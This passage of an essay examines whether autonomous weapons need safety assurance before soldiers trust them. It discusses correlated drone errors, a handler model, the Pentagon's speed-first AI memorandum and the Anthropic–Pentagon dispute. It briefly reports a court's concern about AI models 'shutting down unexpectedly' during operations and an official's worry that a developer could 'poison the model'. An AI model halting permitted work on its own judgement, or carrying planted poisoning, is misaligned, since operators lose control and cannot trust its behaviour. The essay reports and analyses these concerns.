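The psychological claim has some support from inside the Pentagon. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, argues that if a weapon doesn't do what it should, forces that depend on it "will not use the system due to lack of trust". Hall, a retired Air Force colonel, was then an autonomy analyst for the Joint Staff. He expects soldiers to trust a system more if a person at least partly controls it, or if it has shown in training what it can do.

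Safety assurance plausibly must come before trust when soldiers can see the failures. Some F-16 units switched off their collision avoidance software after early errors. But soldiers don't see most assurance work, and their trust often doesn't reflect it. Rescues did more than successful tests to win over the F-16 pilots, and Patriot crews in Iraq trusted a system whose tests had already revealed the kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew.

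Soldiers can grow fond of machines. Wood retells a story about a bomb disposal soldier who, with tears in his eyes, brought in a broken robot and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

People trust machines that lack safety assurance, and sometimes distrust machines that have it. This makes assurance more important, because armies can't rely on soldiers to refuse unsafe weapons.

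### What would justify trusting it

The best argument for the second claim is that no single user sees enough missions to judge whether a system is safe. A soldier who has taken a drone on 200 missions without seeing it pick a wrong target can conclude, by the rule of three, only that it errs on less than 1.5 per cent of missions. That is a poor basis for using it near a town. If 100 soldiers with the same record pool their results, the upper limit on the error rate falls to about 1 mission in 6,700. But somebody has to collect the records and check that no failures were left out and that the missions were alike, which is already a form of safety assurance.

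Armies can trust a new lieutenant without a record of thousands of clean engagements because they have centuries of experience with young officers. They know roughly how lieutenants go wrong, and an instructor who has watched one for a year can draw on that experience. Nobody knows nearly as well how a new neural network will behave, and it can fail on an image that a person would find easy.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as assurance. If it includes any sound evidence that a system is acceptably safe, justified trust requires it almost by definition. If it means a complete safety case before anyone uses the system, trust can be justified without it, because experience in use can also be good evidence, as the F-16 rescues were.

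### The case for assurance first

Weapon safety engineers want safety work to start early, when designs are easier to change. In the process Hall describes, the organisation that wants an autonomous weapon must first weigh its risks against its benefits and check the idea against policy and law. Engineers should finish the initial safety assurance before the programme enters full engineering development. If the weapon misses a safety threshold, officials may have to reconsider the programme. The climb indicator missing from the Vincennes's display, for example, would have been easier to add at the design stage.

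Hall's list of mandatory requirements covers protecting friendly personnel from hostile action, surviving attack and exchanging data with other systems. Surprisingly, none of these directly limits how often the weapon may attack the wrong target, so a weapon could meet all three and still make the same error as the Patriot.

The best argument for requiring safety assurance before fielding a system is that the system can endanger people who have no say in its use. A pilot can switch off a system he distrusts, but a family in a car or an allied pilot flying past can't. Mistakes may also be hard to notice in war, and a force that has reorganised its units around a weapon will be reluctant to withdraw it.

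If assurance meant certainty, no autonomous weapon would qualify. In *Trust or Bust*, a review of research on autonomous weapons, Cools and Maathuis (2024) conclude that trustworthiness is essential. But they accept that nobody can fully assure a weapon's reliability in operations, because its parts may interact unpredictably and it will meet unexpected situations. More than half of the works they list are position papers, so the field relies more on argument than on measurement.

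Other states have a further problem because they can't inspect the evidence of safety. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with nuclear missiles. Inspectors once distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement can show a rival what an AI system will do, so even excellent safety assurance may convince only the country that carried it out.

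### Dogs, drones and their handlers

Soldiers already work with dogs, whose minds nobody can inspect. Wood proposes treating opaque AI systems in a similar way, with a human "handler" in place of a user. The handler would join while engineers were still training the system, see what data it learned from and what mistakes it made, and try to trick it. In the field, the handler would decide whether conditions were right for using the system and be responsible for what it did. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians work out what had gone wrong.

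This approach has advantages over giving a soldier a finished product and a manual. A handler who has watched a drone mistake tractors for armoured vehicles in low sun knows when to keep it on the ground, even if nobody can explain the error. The handler can also act as a check when a decision is being made and there may be no time to read a test report.

Familiarity may increase trust more than it improves judgement, though. Wood writes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that the psychologist is sometimes better at predicting what the animal will do. A handler who has seen 500 exercises is still unlikely to have seen an error that occurs once in 10,000 exercises.

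Software also changes faster than a dog does. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memorandum that calls for the military to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). If weapons followed that schedule, a handler's year of experience with a weapon would soon be with an old version of its software. One person also can't know 50 different drones as well as one dog, although 50 drones running the same program would be easier to know.

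A handler's attachment to a robot is another risk, because an army buys robots partly so that it can lose them instead of people. Wood suggests having the handler work with a program that engineers then load into replaceable vehicles, so that the handler keeps the familiar partner if a vehicle is lost.

The proposal depends on safety assurance and does not replace it. Wood assumes that any weapon a force deploys is already predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects, and says that using a fundamentally unpredictable one would be impermissible. Someone has to establish that predictability before the handler can responsibly use the weapon. Joint training then helps to calibrate trust in a system that has met this standard.

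### Trust between comrades

The political scientist Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks argue in *Trust but Verify* (2018) that reliability alone doesn't create the kind of trust soldiers have in one another. A soldier relies on a rifle because it does the same thing every time. But soldiers know something of each other's values and intentions, so they can expect a comrade to act well in a situation that neither has met before. This matters for autonomous weapons because they are most useful where nobody has planned every action in advance, which is also where a record from familiar situations is least informative.

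Part of this argument is that knowing a comrade would never fire on a child helps a soldier predict what the comrade will do in an unfamiliar town. Tests could in principle support a similar prediction about a drone, but they would have to cover unfamiliar situations and be much more varied than ordinary reliability trials.

The remaining question is moral, and more testing won't settle it. A comrade can care about the people nearby and answer for a bad decision. Cools and Maathuis argue that the standard depends on how people regard the weapon. Reliability and predictability are enough if they regard it as a tool, but a weapon regarded as a moral agent has to meet a higher standard. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles is plainly a tool. But most people would want a person's judgement for telling fighters from farmers in a village, so reliability seems a less adequate standard for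 a drone that has to do this.

Trust between comrades isn't a perfect model either, because the sailors on the Gettysburg shot down aviators from their own strike group.

### As good as a trained crew?

Many defenders of autonomy think autonomous systems should be judged against the error rate of trained people, not against zero errors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came close to this argument in a podcast reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and said a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes" what the target was.

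The basic argument is sound, because requiring machines to be perfect while accepting more errors from people would lead to more deaths. Suppose crews choose a wrong target in 4 of every 1,000 engagements and a machine does so in 2. Keeping the crews until the machine is perfect would result in 20 more attacks on wrong targets in every 10,000 engagements.

It is hard to choose what to compare autonomous systems with. Accident rates vary several-fold between crewed aircraft, and they don't measure errors in choosing targets. Nobody publishes a reliable rate of wrong attacks per engagement for human crews, so the most important number for the comparison is missing. A crew working alone may also be the wrong baseline. If a machine errs less often than a crew alone, but the same crew with the machine's advice would err even less often, then removing the crew is still a mistake.

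It also matters who gets hurt. A crewed cargo plane might have two serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, which together kill two crew members and an average of 0.1 people on the ground. An uncrewed version might have four accidents in the same number of hours, killing no crew and an average of 0.2 people on the ground. Total deaths would fall by 90 per cent, but the risk to people living under the route would double. A fair comparison would give separate figures for crews, other friendly forces and bystanders, and somebody would have to justify accepting more harm to one group in exchange for less harm to another.

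Michael's other example was a laser that defends a base against drones while its soldiers sleep, and he asked who could oppose that. The pilot of a friendly helicopter might, because the laser could mistake the helicopter for a threat. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the same kind of mistake when they believed they were under attack.

### One fault, a hundred drones

Two systems with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. Wood points out that one mistake can spread across many networked vehicles, but not from one dog to another.

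If 100 drones each have a 1 per cent chance of making a wrong attack in a battle, there will be one wrong attack per battle on average. If the drones err independently, ten or more wrong attacks will happen less than once in ten million battles. If they all share one fault that the same conditions trigger, there is a 99 per cent chance of no wrong attacks and a 1 per cent chance of 100.

Real fleets fall somewhere between. If n drones each err with probability p, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two drones' errors:

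standard deviation of the number of errors = √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The same clustering makes tests less informative. For estimating the error rate, n drones tested together are worth only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones:

| Correlation between drones' errors | Average wrong attacks | Standard deviation | Value of testing 100 drones together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 independent drones |
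| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | About 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes nine-tenths of the test redundant. An enemy who discovers the shared weakness can also trigger it in every drone at once.

People share faults too, and the Patriot crews had all had the same training, but crews differ in experience and temperament, so one may hesitate where another fires. A hundred mistaken attacks in an hour could also start a war that the same number spread over twenty years would not. A machine that only matches the average human error rate is therefore not yet as safe as the people it replaces. A force can limit the danger by giving a new software version to a few drones first, but the rest then wait longer for any correction it contains.

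### When there is no time to wait

Hegseth has made the bluntest case for speed, writing in the Department of War memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI behaviour that doesn't fully match what people intend). He listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to remove and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not fixed by law. In a speech that month, he said the Pentagon would treat such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). In September he announced a new command for autonomous warfare because the buying system wasn't keeping pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

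He is right that delay can kill, but how much testing that justifies skipping depends on how many people would die from the delay and how many from the untested weapon. A hypothetical base loses two soldiers a month to drones, and a laser would save one of them, so six months of testing would lead to six deaths. Five helicopters a month, each carrying 20 people, pass within the laser's range, which makes 30 flights in six months. If the laser shot down a fraction p of them, fielding it at once would kill 30 × 20 × p people. The two death tolls are equal when p is 1 per cent.

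By the rule of three, 300 staged passes without a mistake would be enough to show that p is below that. At 25 passes a day, the test would take 12 days, and the delay would lead to less than half a death on average. The base should run the test first, but it shouldn't wait six months. Commanders could also switch the laser off whenever a helicopter was due. Hegseth's sentence applies the same answer to every system, from office software to weapons. He orders monthly reports on the speed of deployment in his memorandum, but its public text includes no requirement to report errors.

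Using an expendable machine doesn't change this calculation much, because its low price is a good reason to accept losing it but not to accept the harm it might do if it hits something.

The Air Force makes a more careful argument for taking risks. After a YFQ-42A drone crashed in April 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response supported its approach "to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. An exercise with a competing drone, Anduril's YFQ-44A, continued the same week.

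This argument is persuasive for an uncrewed aircraft in the California desert, where the crash revealed an error that might otherwise have appeared over a town or beside a crewed fighter. It is also compatible with putting assurance first, since flight tests produce much of the evidence. But almost any result could be said to support the approach, because a test without a crash would have been taken as proof that the aircraft worked, while the crash was taken as proof that the programme was learning. A better test of the approach is whether the Air Force postpones fielding when new faults keep appearing. Helfrich also praised the approach for speeding up the programme, and pressure to move quickly discourages postponement.

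Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the White House's June memorandum on military AI relies on safety work done alongside adoption rather than required before it. That can work for faults that testers can correct before they hurt anyone, but it doesn't protect the first people harmed by a fault that testers find too late.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute partly about reliability reached the courts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon later asked the companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

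The company's chief executive gave his reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that without proper oversight the weapons couldn't exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day. He said that Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

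Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said earlier on social media that the Pentagon did not want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando (2026)). He also said it would "not let any company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Salcedo (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

Parnell's denial doesn't rule out the weapons that Amodei refused to support, because their use can still include some human involvement. US policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service explains that an officer can exercise it by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that Hegseth's January memorandum had apparently removed the requirement for human judgement, but the memorandum's public text doesn't mention the requirement,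 and the Congressional Research Service still described it as current policy in April.

Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile and drone swarm scenarios he put to it. He rejected the exceptions because he couldn't predict every use for the next 20 years, and said he needed a partner who wouldn't "wig out in the middle". Fortune (2026) reports that he also worried a rogue developer could "poison the model". Anthropic disputes parts of his account of the talks.

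President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

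Amodei feared that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't, which is mainly a safety problem, while Hegseth and Michael feared that it would stop working when troops needed it, which is a reliability problem. Both failures can happen, but neither side published an error rate for people or machines.

The appeals court ruled on whether Hegseth had acted within his powers, which didn't require it to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for weapons. At a hearing in May, two of its judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be reason enough for the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). Both sides could thus use unpredictability as an argument, Anthropic against putting the model in weapons and the government against depending on the company.

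The Pentagon has a good argument that officials who answer to voters should decide which military risks to accept. Anthropic has a good argument that a maker knows its product's weaknesses and shouldn't have to sell it for a job it can't do. These positions are compatible if a company may decline and the government may buy elsewhere, as Amodei accepted, but the substitute may be no more reliable. As of April, there was no public sign that the Pentagon was using any such model inside an autonomous weapon.

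### Safe, but lawful and effective?

The phrase "any lawful use" defines only what the supplier permits and is not a safety standard. Hall describes a legal review by authorised lawyers as separate from the safety endorsement.

A legal review before purchase can't establish whether every later attack will be lawful. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and requires proportionality, meaning that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A drone might identify a fuel truck correctly every time and never endanger its own side. Yet destroying the truck could be lawful on an empty road and a crime an hour later beside a crowded market. Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to turn such rules into software have mostly failed, and that no practical method can yet reproduce the judgement that proportionality requires, so a commander still has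 to make it.

Effectiveness also needs its own evidence. In one of Hall's illustrative requirements, an autonomous system must pass on a target's position within two minutes. A drone could meet every safety and legal requirement and still take ten minutes, which is long enough for a target such as a truck to leave.
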